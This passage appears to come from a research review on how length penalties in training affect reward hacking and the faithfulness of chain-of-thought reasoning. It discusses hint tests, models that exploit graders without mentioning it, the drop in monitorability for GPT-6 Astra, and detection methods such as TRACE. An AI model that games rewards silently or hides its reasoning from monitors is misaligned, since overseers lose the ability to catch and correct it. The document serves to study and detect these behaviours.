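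For the studies by UK AISI and Hu and colleagues, the comparison between runs is more informative than the limit. UK AISI changed only the KL penalty, so a limit that applied to both runs can't by itself explain why traces were less faithful with the penalty. The limit might still help explain why Qwen's traces so often didn't mention the exploit in the run without the penalty.

Hu and colleagues told every model that its reasoning "should be brief", but the reward didn't enforce this. The instruction was the same whether the prompt asked for exploits or forbade them, so it can't explain why the larger Qwen model acknowledged 98% of its exploits under one prompt and 1% under the other. It may still have made the models less likely to mention exploits, because brief reasoning has to leave something out.

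Gemma acknowledged 89% of its exploits when the prompt forbade them and none when it had learned about them from documents. These results are harder to interpret because the researchers changed the prompt, the model's earlier training and the KL penalty between those runs, and any of the three could have caused the difference.

### The drop in monitorability with GPT-6 Astra

These experiments used small and medium-sized open models, mostly with exploits the researchers planted. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra show less disclosure in a frontier model, but they provide much less evidence about the cause.

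Astra's traces tend to be shorter than those of GPT-5.6 Sol, but length doesn't seem to explain the whole drop in monitorability. According to the model card, as quoted by The Stack, Astra has "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths". This means that even when the two models write about the same amount, a monitor that reads both the trace and the actions usually gets less information from Astra.

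Models may also leave exploits unmentioned because they can do more without written reasoning. Outside testers found that Astra could solve much harder maths problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier OpenAI models could, although it may have seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and concludes that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Length pressure could also most easily remove a description of an exploit on those tasks.

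Part of this ability may come from Astra's design. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through some of the same layers more than once. This lets a model do more computation before it writes each token. The safety experts Fortune interviewed were less worried about the effect on Astra than about other developers taking the technique so far that nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

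Researchers at OpenAI attribute the drop to a jump in capability and say that neither the architecture nor direct training pressure on the trace was responsible. This leaves open whether length pressure contributed, because a token budget puts pressure on a trace regardless of its content. A developer could truthfully deny training against the content of traces and still have rewarded the model for writing less.

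When a prompt mentioned that a monitor would read its trace, Astra shortened its reasoning more on tasks where it was misbehaving than on other tasks. A length penalty could have taught it to write less in general, but doesn't obviously explain this difference. When a model like this exploits a reward and leaves a very short trace, the cause could be length pressure in training or a single sentence in the prompt.

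## What happens to disclosure when reasoning is shortened?

Several groups have trained models to reason more briefly and then given them hint tests. Some of the models disclosed hints less often than before, and others more often. Two groups reached opposite conclusions about the same trained models, largely because they counted different things as disclosure. The other disagreements are harder to resolve.

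### The same models, scored in two ways

Arora and Zanette trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on maths problems, using length penalties of several strengths. The strongest penalty (α = 0.4) reduced the 7B model's average response on MATH from 4,044 tokens to 1,719 and its accuracy from 93% to 83%. A later version of their paper added a hint test, which counted a trace as faithful if it contained words from the hint, such as "Stanford" and "professor". By this measure, faithfulness fell as the penalty rose.

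The model trained with no penalty was an imperfect baseline because its responses had also become shorter. The cause was later confirmed to be training code that divided by response length.

In 2026, two researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B with Arora and Zanette's reward and maths problems, and found that disclosure rose. They then gave the models 5,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects, once without a hint and once with one. They kept only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, and had a language model judge whether the trace gave the hint as a reason for the switch.

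Disclosure rose with penalty strength and the number of training steps, and roughly in proportion to how much the model's traces had shortened on a separate set of maths problems. Qwen3-4B showed no clear loss of accuracy on competition maths, unlike the 7B model at an α of 0.4.

The two groups would score some traces in opposite ways. Suppose a model answers C without a hint and B when the prompt mentions that a Stanford professor favours B. Its trace reads:

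> A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, but I should work this out for myself. The treaty came after the war, which rules out A and D. B fits better than C.

A search for "professor" counts this as disclosure, but the judge doesn't, because the model wrote that it had set the professor's opinion aside. The judge's verdict seems more accurate, since the model chose B only after seeing the hint.

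If training mainly removes traces like this one, the two measures can move in opposite directions. The figures below are invented, and each column covers 100 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer.

| What the trace does | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the hint | 20 | 45 |
| Mentions the hint but sets it aside | 60 | 15 |
| Gives the hint as a reason | 20 | 40 |

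The share of traces that mention the hint falls from 80% to 55%, while the share that give it as a reason doubles from 20% to 40%. Researchers who count mentions would report a fall in faithfulness, while those who count stated reasons would report a rise, and both would have counted correctly. For silent exploits, the most important change is that the share of traces leaving out the hint more than doubles, from 20% to 45%, which neither group's finding would include.

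Something like this may have happened in the real models. The two researchers reran the hint test on Arora and Zanette's trained models. They first counted mentions of the hint, and the results fell within the original margin of error for all but one model. But when they asked the judge whether the answer depended on the hint, disclosure rose with the length penalty for every type of hint they tried.

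A trace that gives the hint as a reason also mentions it. So if traces mentioned the hint less often but gave it as a reason more often, they must also have left it out more often.

That inference holds only if both trends occur with the same prompts. To reproduce the original figures, the researchers had to try different positions for the hint, and disclosure differed considerably depending on whether the hint came at the start, middle or end of the prompt. They used the middle for their main results because other studies usually do and because models switched answers most often with the hint there. The fall in mentions may therefore have come from one position and the rise in stated reasons from another.

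### Whether shorter traces explain the rise

Researchers at Anthropic had already noticed that shorter reasoning traces tended to be more faithful. A length penalty might therefore raise disclosure simply by making a model write short traces more often.

To test this, the two researchers grouped Qwen3-4B's traces by length and measured disclosure in each group before and after training. They then calculated how often the original model would have disclosed the hint if its traces had been as short as the trained model's.

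Suppose the original model discloses the hint in 60% of its short traces and 30% of its long ones, and that 20% of its traces are short. Its overall rate is

0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 30% = 36%

After training, 80% of the traces are short. If length were the only thing that had changed, the rate would be

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%

If the trained model actually discloses the hint 80% of the time, the rate has risen by 44 percentage points. The change in length accounts for 18 of these and leaves the other 26, or 59% of the rise, unexplained. The rates in this example are made up, but the researchers did find that 59% of the rise was unexplained under the strongest penalty. They caution that the calculation doesn't prove length caused the other 41%.

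They couldn't explain the rest of the rise. They couldn't find a pattern in the model's activations that reliably corresponded to faithfulness. Among traces of similar length, the model disclosed the hint more often in those with more backtracking. From reading such traces, they guessed that a model sometimes goes back and forth between its own answer and the hinted one until it cites the hint to break the deadlock. But the penalty made backtracking rarer during the maths training, so this doesn't obviously explain why disclosure increased.

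The trend might also reverse if traces became even shorter. Disclosure peaked at roughly the same trace length in every version of Qwen3-4B. The researchers could cut the model's output only to about 15% of its original length before its abilities began to collapse, and they suggest that further shortening could take the model past that peak. An empty trace can't disclose anything, so disclosure has to fall eventually. A developer with more computing power and a better training method might shorten traces further than they did.

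They also showed the model its own trace and asked it directly whether the hint had been a significant influence, then asked it to confirm that the hint had not been. The reversed question was meant to catch a model that tends to say yes to everything. A model scored one point for admitting the influence both times and half a point for admitting it once.

When their traces had mentioned the hint, the models trained with a penalty were more likely to admit using it. The same was true when the researchers gave them the original model's traces to read. That makes the result harder to interpret, because a model reading another model's trace can't be reporting its own reasons. The penalty may have changed how the model judges text more than how honestly it describes itself. The improvement was also limited to traces that mentioned the hint, so it provides little evidence about traces that don't.

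### Another test of Qwen3-4B

*Length Penalties Make Chain-of-Thought Less Monitorable* (Little, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B with a length penalty. After training, misleading hints influenced the models' answers about as much as before, but a monitor could less often tell from the trace that a hint was responsible. The models kept most of their accuracy on multiple-choice questions, so a developer who checked only accuracy and token counts would have considered the training a success.

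A news summary, NeuronFeed's *Length penalties in AI reasoning models reduce transparency without stopping bias*, reports that for the shortest traces, the monitor's detection rate fell from 60% to 48% for the 4B model and from 69% to 49% for the 14B model. The pattern held across five sets of questions.

The hint remained about as influential, but written evidence of its use became rarer. The argument about silent exploits predicts this same pattern for exploits.

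Little also checked whether the traces had lost text at random. According to NeuronFeed, Little deleted random sentences from the original model's traces until they were as short as the trained model's. For example, if 12 sentences are randomly deleted from a 20-sentence trace, a hint mentioned in one sentence will still be mentioned 40% of the time, and a hint mentioned in two sentences about 65% of the time. The trained models mentioned hints far less often than the randomly cut traces did, so training had removed mentions of the hint at a higher rate than other text.

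This comparison differs from the one that produced the 59% figure. The two researchers compared the trained model with the original model's naturally short traces, which may come from cases where it accepted the hint quickly. Little's comparison used long traces with sentences randomly removed. A trained model could disclose hints more often than the naturally short traces do and less often than the randomly cut ones. But the overall disclosure rate rose in one experiment and fell in the other, so the choice of comparison can't explain the whole conflict.

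The difference between mentioning a hint and depending on it probably can't either, because Little's monitor had to attribute the answer to the hint, much as the judge did in the other experiment.

The training questions could be part of the explanation. NeuronFeed calls four of the five question sets "transfer benchmarks", which suggests that the models had trained on questions like those in the fifth, MMLU-Pro-R. If so, the penalty shortened the same kind of reasoning that the hint test later examined. The two researchers trained only on maths, so any effect on MMLU had to carry over from a different kind of problem. The wording and position of the hints could matter too, since moving the hints alone changed disclosure considerably in the earlier rerun.

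These results don't yet justify a general claim that shortening reasoning raises or lowers disclosure. The rise is well documented, in several models and a replication, but its cause is unknown. The result showing a fall is more relevant to monitoring, because it measures both how much the hint influenced the answer and whether a reader could tell.

### When the model becomes less predictable

In October 2026, Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared three kinds of length pressure on the same models: a hard cap, a target length given in the prompt, and a reward adjustment based on a response's length relative to others in its group. Under the third, correct responses to a problem gained reward if they were shorter and lost it if they were longer. Wrong responses could lose reward for being long but never gained any for being short.

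They trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B on 2,223 competition maths problems. They tested the target-length models at 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, which made 15 combinations of model and method in all.

Their measure of faithfulness, mentioned earlier, is how much a trace helps another model, the predictor, guess the first one's answers to related questions. It has nothing to do with admitting a hint. For example, a model decides whether a patient is likely to have diabetes. The predictor sees that decision and has to guess the model's answer for a second patient who is identical apart from a higher genetic risk. It guesses once without the first trace and once with it. The score is

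(accuracy with the trace − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the trace and 80% of the time with it, the score is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%, because the trace removes a third of the predictor's errors.

By this measure, faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations. There were also some clear exceptions.

| Model | Length pressure | Reduction in trace length | Faithfulness score |
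|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B | Target length | About 70% | Fell from 38.4% to about 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | Comparison within the group | 75% | Fell from 32.7% to 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Comparison within the group | 65% | Rose from 29.8% to 33.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Hard cap | 42% | Did not fall |
| Olmo3-7B | Hard cap | 29% | Did not fall |

The penalty based on comparison within the group lowered the score for one Qwen model and raised it for the other, so the form of the penalty doesn't determine the result by itself. Trace length doesn't either. Qwen3-8B's score rose when its traces averaged about 350 tokens. Olmo3-7B wrote nearly three times as much with a 3,000-token target, and its score fell by 18 points.

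A better explanation is that many of the models became less consistent. If a model answers yes to the same question 60% of the time, even a perfect predictor can be right only 60% of the time. Lewis-Lim and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question to estimate this limit. In most of the cases where faithfulness fell, the drop in this limit accounted for more than half of the loss. Across the 15 combinations, changes in faithfulness correlated more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with trace length (0.46).

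Before training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and for 1% of the others. It named glucose as the deciding factor in its traces, which made its next answer very easy to predict from them. After training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it predicted diabetes in 91% of samples for patients with diabetic glucose levels, about half for those with prediabetic levels and a quarter for those with normal levels. It still named glucose as the main factor, but its faithfulness score fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

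The model still stated the factor it relied on, but it relied on that factor less regularly. This is a problem for anyone who uses traces to predict behaviour, though a different one from an exploit going unmentioned.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, found a similar link using another definition of faithfulness. They compared the earlier steps that a model's answer depended on with the steps that logically supported it. On maths problems and questions that require several facts, models tended to be less certain of their answers when the two sets of steps matched poorly. They didn't study length penalties, but their result also suggests that a low faithfulness score can reflect a model's uncertainty as well as an incomplete trace.

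Training sometimes made the traces less useful when the second patient's details were enough to change the model's answer. In these cases, the original traces already lowered the predictor's accuracy by 2–3 percentage points, and training lowered it by another 3–8 points in 10 of the 15 combinations. A typical trace named the main factor and dismissed the minor one, so the predictor didn't expect the minor one to change the answer. A monitor looking for an unusual influence would face the same difficulty.

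### Which influences stayed visible

Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured monitorability separately. They added something to the prompt that might influence the answer, then had a monitor decide from the trace alone whether it did. They scored the monitor with Guan and colleagues' measure, which Xiong and colleagues also used.

In one test for flattery, the model had to help a user make a decision, and the prompt included evidence of what the user wanted to hear, such as a summary of their views or a set of emails. The score never fell by more than 0.08, even when traces were up to 70% shorter. The shortest traces still began by summarising the user's profile and connecting it to the answer.

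The other test used 150 medical questions. The researchers added a sentence claiming that most colleagues favoured a certain wrong answer, or that doctors most often chose it. Scores for most of the shortened models fell by 0.1 or less. But with a target of 512 tokens, scores for all three models fell by more than 0.2, with Qwen3-4B dropping from 0.87 to 0.62.

The difference between the test results may come from how much the model needed to write. To tailor advice to someone whose views appear only in their emails, a model first has to infer those views, and it may do that in the trace. It doesn't have to infer anything to use a sentence that names the wrong answer. If this is right, the first influences to disappear from the trace are the ones a model can act on immediately, as the argument about simple exploits would lead us to expect. But the researchers didn't test this explanation,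 and some of the flattery prompts stated the user's preference outright.

Again, the number of tokens left in the reasoning mattered less than how much had been cut from its original length. Olmo3-7B trained with a target of 512 tokens wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B trained with a hard cap, but it scored 0.49 for monitorability on the medical questions, while Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. Larger cuts relative to the original length tended to go with larger losses in monitorability, with a correlation of 0.68. A developer therefore can't set a single minimum length that is safe for every model.

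After training shortened its reasoning, Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the medical hints it followed. Among answers that followed a hint's suggestion, the monitor judged that the model appeared to ignore the hint in 40%, compared with 6% before training. In one case, the hint said that doctors most often chose cyproheptadine, but the right answer was dantrolene. The original model chose cyproheptadine and gave the hint as its reason, while the shortened model argued for the same drug on clinical grounds.

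Qwen3-4B more often kept the hint but presented it as agreement with a conclusion the model had already reached. One trace read "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect". The share of traces like this rose from 11% to 37%. A search for the word "colleagues" would count all of them as disclosure.

The models wrote less but still included a medical argument, so these traces aren't much like "Edit file, run tests". The target length may be partly responsible, because it penalises responses that are too short as well as those that are too long. A model already at the target gains nothing by removing a sentence about its colleagues. Maths training may also have taught the models to keep text that leads to an answer, and a clinical argument looks like that even when the hint determined the choice.

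Inconsistent answers can distort hint tests too. Suppose a model follows a hint on 20 questions and admits it every time, but also switches to the hinted answer by chance on another two. A test that counts every switch gives a disclosure rate of 20 out of 22, or 91%. If training makes the model less consistent and the chance switches rise to five, the rate falls to 80%, although the model still admits every hint it uses. Lewis-Lim and colleagues adjusted their score for chance switches. The two researchers who found a rise in disclosure counted every switch, so less consistent answers would have made the rise look smaller. Chance switches could also exaggerate a fall in any test that doesn't correct for them.

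### Why a hint test can't show a learned exploit going silent

None of these experiments appears to have rewarded an exploit during the training that shortened the traces. Arora and Zanette, Lewis-Lim and colleagues, and the two researchers who reused Arora and Zanette's reward all trained on maths problems with known answers, and gave the models no hint or loophole to exploit. Little's misleading hints still influenced the models about as much as before, which suggests that training hadn't rewarded the models for following them.

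The argument about silent exploits depends on competition between rollouts like B and C, which use the same exploit with and without an explanation. Maths training of this kind lacks that competition because its successful rollouts are supposed to be honest solutions. The penalty can teach the model to omit a repeated calculation, but not an admission of cheating, since the model had no cheating to admit.

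In a hint test, the model also can't practise the shortcut as it can a learned exploit. Each test pairs a new question with a new suggestion, and the model earns nothing for following it. The model can easily quote the hint from the prompt, but it may have to describe a learned exploit in its own words because no sentence in the prompt corresponds to it.

Hint tests therefore show whether a general habit of brevity, which a model learned on problems it solved honestly, also removes evidence of an outside influence as a side effect. Lewis-Lim and colleagues' results suggest that moderate shortening often doesn't remove this evidence. This counts against the idea that any length pressure makes traces useless to a monitor. The results are much weaker evidence about a length penalty applied while a model is exploiting its tests, because that penalty would act directly on the model's explanation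 of the exploit.

The side effect could still matter. A developer might train one model on maths and coding together, with a length penalty on both and a loophole in some of the coding tasks. If the model had already learned to write briefly from the maths, it might from the start produce more exploits that its reasoning doesn't mention, and training could then reinforce them. Little's results make this more plausible, but disclosure rose on MMLU, which makes it less plausible.

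Lewis-Lim and colleagues describe two other experiments that measured monitorability directly. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability, and confirmed this in toy tasks with a penalty on traces above a fixed length. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found no consistent effect from penalizing word count, but their models learned to exploit the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program that counts words by looking for spaces would find very few. Such a trace could contain all the original reasoning, and a monitor that reads Chinese could still follow it.

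The write-up of the MMLU experiment also reports a code-editing test in which the model with the most heavily shortened reasoning left out parts of the code it had to return. A judge found no sign of that decision in the trace. The same kind of training had increased the model's disclosure of hints, so a good score on a hint test doesn't guarantee that a model will mention other shortcuts.

The models in these hint tests were all small, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. More capable models can do more without written reasoning, so a frontier model might not need to write out an explanation that a 4B model needs to reach an answer. A length penalty could then remove that explanation with little loss of reward.

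## Does pressure for short reasoning make shortcuts more common?

Length pressure could change both how often a model uses an exploit and what it writes about the exploit. Cheating is often less work than doing the task, so it usually takes fewer tokens. Wang et al. based their detection method on the observation that models exploit a loophole when doing so is easier than solving the actual task. If the exploit and the honest solution both pass, a length penalty gives more reward to whichever is shorter.

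### When the exploit is shorter than honest work

Suppose a model is trained with Arora and Zanette's reward, with α set to 0.4, and attempts a coding task four times. Three rollouts solve the task honestly in 2,000 tokens each. The fourth edits the test and uses 200 tokens. All four pass. Each honest rollout is 0.58 standard deviations longer than average, and the exploit is 1.73 standard deviations shorter. The table shows the results, and those for an exploit that uses 6,000 tokens.

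| Case | Honest reward | Exploit reward | Honest advantage | Exploit advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit takes 200 tokens | 0.74 | 0.94 | −0.07 | +0.20 |
| Exploit takes 6,000 tokens | 0.86 | 0.66 | +0.07 | −0.20 |
| No length penalty | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The model would learn nothing from this group without the penalty, but adding the penalty makes the short exploit more likely and the honest, intended solutions less likely.

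The formula standardises lengths, so an exploit of 1,900 tokens would earn the same here as one of 200. In practice, honest rollouts vary in length, which would often obscure such a small reduction, but it could still matter if it were consistent.

Arora and Zanette prove that, in a simplified setting, the model that maximises their length-penalised reward always gives the shortest correct response. The proof assumes that the model can assign any probabilities to a fixed list of responses, at least one of which is correct for each prompt. They present the result as reassuring because accuracy stays perfect while length falls. But "correct" here means whatever the grader accepts, so if the shortest accepted response is an exploit, the proof implies that the reward-maximising model uses it every time. With a plain outcome reward, any mixture of accepted responses is equally good.

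Real training stops well short of this optimum. The proof also treats the penalty as a fixed function of length, while the penalty used in training depends on the other responses in the group.

The length penalty should matter most on tasks that the model can already do honestly. There, the honest solution and the exploit earn the same outcome reward, so the penalty favours the exploit if it takes less reasoning. On tasks where honest attempts fail, the outcome reward already favours the exploit. The penalty could therefore spread an exploit from hard tasks to easy ones. Thaman found that models exploited more when the honest route took more work. A test could check whether length pressure narrows that difference by raising the exploit rate on the easier versions.

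### When the exploit takes longer

Some exploits take more tokens than honest work because the model has to search for them. The o3 checkpoint that decoded a hint character by character could have followed its instructions in far less text. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, reports that several sources have seen exploits come to require more steps and more complex ones. A length penalty discourages these longer exploits if honest rollouts also pass, as in the second row of the table.

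A length penalty's protection against complicated exploits may not last. Once a model has learned where the grading code is and how to replace it, it may need only a few hundred tokens to do so again. The penalty could therefore delay the discovery of an exploit and then speed up its spread. It also offers little protection on tasks that the model can't solve honestly, because there is no shorter correct rollout that would earn a higher reward than the exploit.

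### Laziness and error after maths training

A model that attempts the task and gets it wrong has made an error, not used an exploit, and normally receives no reward. Researchers call a model lazy when it does less than the task requires. This is an exploit only if the grader accepts the incomplete work.

The two researchers who found that disclosure rose on MMLU also looked for laziness in the same models. They tested Qwen3-4B on two kinds of task that differed from the maths problems they had trained it on.

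One was a spelling check, in which the model had to count the errors in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained a single mistake, "independant". The original model recited the text word by word and was right in 94% of 100 attempts. After 100 training steps with α at 0.4, accuracy fell to 84%. In about half of the wrong answers, the model had considered the text a paragraph at a time and reported no mistakes.

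This amounts to about eight of the 16 wrong answers, compared with six wrong answers of any kind before training, so the shorter method could account for most of the increase. The researchers put the difference at about 2.3 standard deviations, which is unlikely to be due to chance, but it comes from a single text. They also compared the trained model only with the original, not with one trained on the same problems without a penalty, so the maths training itself could have caused some of the drop.

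The model could still check each word, and it did so again when told to think step by step. It also chose between the two methods at the start of its trace, before it had used many tokens. Training had apparently changed which method it chose, which is a larger change than trimming a few sentences from the same method.

The result shows that a less thorough method caused errors. It doesn't show an exploit, because a wrong count earns no reward and the trace shows which method the model used.

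The other test used code refactoring, or reorganising code without changing what it does. The model had to move one method out of a class, make it a standalone function, update any code that called it, and return the complete program. The researchers compared the original model, a version trained for 100 steps without a length penalty, and the version trained most heavily for short reasoning, which had 100 steps with α at 0.4 and another 60 at 0.6. Each model attempted each task 50 times.

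The shortened model's accuracy dropped sharply on two of the tasks. It usually wrote the new function correctly and began copying the class, but it often stopped where the moved method used to be, leaving out the methods that came after it.

None of the missing methods needed changes in these two tasks. To test whether the model was also avoiding real work, the researchers reordered the class so that a later method did need an edit. Performance recovered completely, and they concluded that the model was still doing the essential part of the task and skipping only the copying.

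That account reasonably describes what the model omitted, but the task asked for the complete program. A user who replaced the original file with the model's answer would lose working code. The benchmark counted these answers as failures, so the model was skipping work rather than exploiting the scoring.

With a weaker grader, leaving out code could have been an exploit. If the tests had checked only the function that the model moved, the incomplete program would have passed with fewer tokens than the complete one, and a length penalty would have reinforced the omission. Arora and Zanette's penalty covers the answer as well as the trace, so leaving out code reduces the penalty. A penalty that counted only the trace might not have produced this habit.

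A judge found no sign in the traces that the model had decided to leave code out. The model may have decided this without writing it down, or it may have just stopped copying when it reached that point in the answer. Either way, if a grader had accepted the incomplete program, the trace would not have revealed the exploit.

### Whether fewer second thoughts mean more shortcuts

Length pressure might also lead to more shortcuts by making a model less likely to reconsider its first idea. After Arora and Zanette trained a model with a length penalty, its average number of backtracks per answer on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, fell from 19.14 to 6.39.

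Backtracking fell by 67%, but shorter responses would contain less of it even if the rate per token stayed the same. It became rarer per token only if the responses shrank by less than 67%. Whether they did depends on which of Arora and Zanette's models the figures describe, and the two researchers don't say. At an α of 0.4, Arora and Zanette cut the 7B model's responses on these problems by 59%, from 4,086 tokens to 1,678. For that model, the figures would mean that backtracking per token fell by about a fifth. They cut the 1.5B model's responses by 74%, from 5,278 tokens to 1,395, so for that model backtracking per token would have risen by about a quarter.

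The two researchers' own count of "wait" was per token, which avoids this problem. The rate fell in maths. On MMLU, where a model could take a shortcut, the rate in answers that followed a hint was about the same with α at 0.4 as with no penalty. This weakens the case that less backtracking leads to more shortcuts.

It is unclear whether reconsidering prevents exploits. A model that reconsiders may notice that editing a test is against the rules, or that the test file is editable.

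### Exploit rates at different levels of effort

Many models have a setting for how much they reason, so researchers can compare exploit rates at different settings without training anything. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) did this with six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, most of them released in 2025. It used eight tasks in which a model could score well by doing something unintended. In one, the model had to record sales but could reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale. In another, it had to summarise an article, but the file was empty, and it could pass a simple format check by inventing a summary.

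For two Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, low effort meant 2,480 reasoning tokens and high effort meant 16,000. The other models used their built-in "low" and "high" settings. The study measured exploits mainly from what the models did, so a model that stopped describing its exploits would not have appeared to cheat less.

All six models exploited more often at high effort than at low effort. The difference was largest for OpenAI's models, and the error bars overlapped for three of the six models. If having less room to reason pushed models towards shortcuts, we would expect the opposite.

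Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues considered that more reasoning could give models a chance to reconsider, if they cheat on instinct and reason in broadly well-behaved ways, or could increase cheating, if they cheat as a result of reasoning. The overall trend favours the second account, but every model had at least one task on which it exploited less at high effort. On the sales task, the Claude models cheated less with more reasoning, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated more.

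The two Claude models exploited less often at low reasoning effort than at high effort, but with no reasoning they exploited at least as often as at high effort. The effect of shortening a model's traces could therefore depend on how much a developer shortens them.

A token budget may also have little effect if the model rarely comes near it. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 with budgets of 32,000 and 4,000 thinking tokens per request. The model used a median of 17,800 thinking tokens to write its initial programs under the larger budget and 18,600 under the smaller one. It spread these over many requests, typically using only about 400 in each, so it rarely approached either limit. If the same happened on some of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' tasks, it could help explain why the differences were small.

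*SpecBench* (2026) compares the score that a coding agent optimises with a measure of how well it did the task, and reports that the gap widens as the agent gets more steps. This suggests that a tighter limit can leave less room for exploits, although the limit in this study is on actions, not reasoning.

Low effort can also lead agents to attempt smaller changes. In *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), agents have four hours to improve how a machine-learning system is trained. At the lowest effort, 8% of submissions changed the learning algorithm, compared with 64% at the highest. Agents at low effort mostly adjusted things like budgets, logging and optimisation settings. In runs with OpenAI's Codex, the median number of evaluations rose from 4 at the lowest effort setting to 16 at the highest, and the median number of edited lines rose from 18 to 246.

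These figures measure how much work the agents did and what kind, not whether any of them cheated. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) found that at higher effort, agents can spend a smaller share of their reasoning on drawing conclusions from what they already know, and more on looking things up, verifying results and recovering from mistakes. The pattern varied a great deal between tasks, but it resembles the spelling test result, where the model with shortened reasoning stopped checking carefully.

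### Why a setting is different from a penalty

A lower effort setting limits a model for one task, while training with a length penalty changes which behaviour the model learns to prefer. In the worked example, the exploit becomes more common because it earns more reward over many attempts. Lowering the effort setting on a finished model doesn't reward the exploit. Effort settings and length training can overlap, though, because some developers train their effort levels under different token limits.

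Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The trained models exploited rewards between 32% and 170% more often in relative terms. The average increase was 301% on coding tasks, to about four times the original rate, and 43% on other tasks. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, since some of the models from before this training couldn't get far enough into the harder tasks to cheat. The comparison shows an effect of training models to reason, but it didn't include training them to reason more briefly.

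*Little* trained models with a length penalty, and misleading hints influenced them about as much as before. This is some evidence that length penalties don't make shortcuts more common in general. But like the other hint tests, it can't show whether a penalty makes a shorter exploit more common when that exploit earns reward.

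## How can silent exploits be detected and reduced when reasoning must be short?

The most reliable way to catch a silent exploit is to check the work itself. On the `median` task, a developer can restore the original test file and rerun it. But this only catches exploits of loopholes the developer has thought of, and a developer who knew about a loophole would usually close it.

A second model can look for unknown loopholes by reading the whole rollout, including the code. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested this on 517 coding rollouts covering 54 kinds of exploit. GPT-5.2's detection rate was 45% when it judged each rollout alone and 63% when it compared several side by side. Models had more trouble detecting exploits that depend on the meaning of the task than ones visible in the code's syntax.

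### Measuring how early the answer is settled

Wang et al.'s method, TRACE, doesn't look for an admission. It measures how much of its reasoning a model needs before it can earn the reward:

1. Take a finished rollout and cut its trace off at several points, such as 10%, 20% and 30% of the way through.
2. At each cut, end the reasoning and make the model answer immediately. For maths, Wang et al. sampled five answers at each point.
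3. Score those answers with the same reward that training used, and take the average.
4. Plot the average reward against the share of the trace that the model kept. The area under the curve is the TRACE score.

Suppose TRACE cuts the reasoning at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of its length. A model that copies a leaked answer might earn average rewards of 0.8, 1, 1, 1 and 1, so the area under its reward curve is about 0.98. A model that works the problem out might earn 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, for an area of about 0.28. TRACE flags a rollout if its area is above the average for the same model before reinforcement learning.

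Wang et al. (ICLR 2026) tested the method on models they had trained to exploit planted loopholes. In one maths task, the number at the start of each question looked like a problem ID but was the correct answer. In another, the grader accepted any negative number. They labelled exploits of a leaked answer without reading the trace, by replacing the leaked answer with a wrong one and checking whether the model still solved the problem.

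TRACE had higher F1 scores than a much larger model that read the traces. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of exploits caught with the share of flags that were right. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained on leaked maths answers, TRACE scored nearly 1.0 and the trace reader about 0.7. For leaked code solutions, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the trace reader less than 0.1.

The negative-number loophole shows how reading the trace can miss an exploit. In one rollout, the model reached 22 in its reasoning and then answered −22. The trace contained nothing unusual, but models trained on this loophole gave negative answers even when their reasoning was cut off early.

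Wang et al. also varied how much work an exploit took. They gave some models the answer directly and others a calculation that produced it, such as 3 × 3 + 3 in place of 12. The models took longer to learn the harder versions, but all eventually earned close to the maximum reward. The trace reader caught exploits of the calculated hints, where the models wrote out the calculation, but missed many exploits of the direct ones. This fits the prediction that longer exploits stay visible for longer, though none of these runs had a length penalty.

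### When honest traces are short too

A length penalty could make TRACE work better or worse, depending on what it removes from honest reasoning. Suppose an honest trace of 1,000 tokens reaches the solution at token 600, followed by 400 tokens of checking. If forced answers fail before token 600 and pass after it, the score is 0.4. If a penalty removes 300 tokens of checking, the solution is still at token 600 but the trace is only 700 tokens long, so the score falls to 0.14. An exploit with a score near 1 would then be easier to distinguish from honest reasoning.

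But the penalty might also teach the model to do more of its reasoning without writing it down. If the model can solve the problem almost as soon as it has read it, its honest score is also close to 1, and TRACE would flag it. Wang et al. acknowledge a similar limit. They expect TRACE to work on tasks that require reasoning, but not on tasks a model can solve in a single forward pass or guess from the options.

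On the `median` task, a capable model could probably either fix the function or edit the test without any reasoning, so TRACE couldn't distinguish the two. The exploits that length pressure could most easily keep out of the written reasoning are also simple, but TRACE can still catch them if the honest solution is hard.

The threshold would also need to change. Before training, the model wrote long traces, so its average score from then is a poor standard once it has learned to be brief. For models that overthink, Wang et al. suggest measuring how far scores have shifted on questions with no loophole. The same correction should help with length penalties, but only if the developer has questions known to have no loophole.

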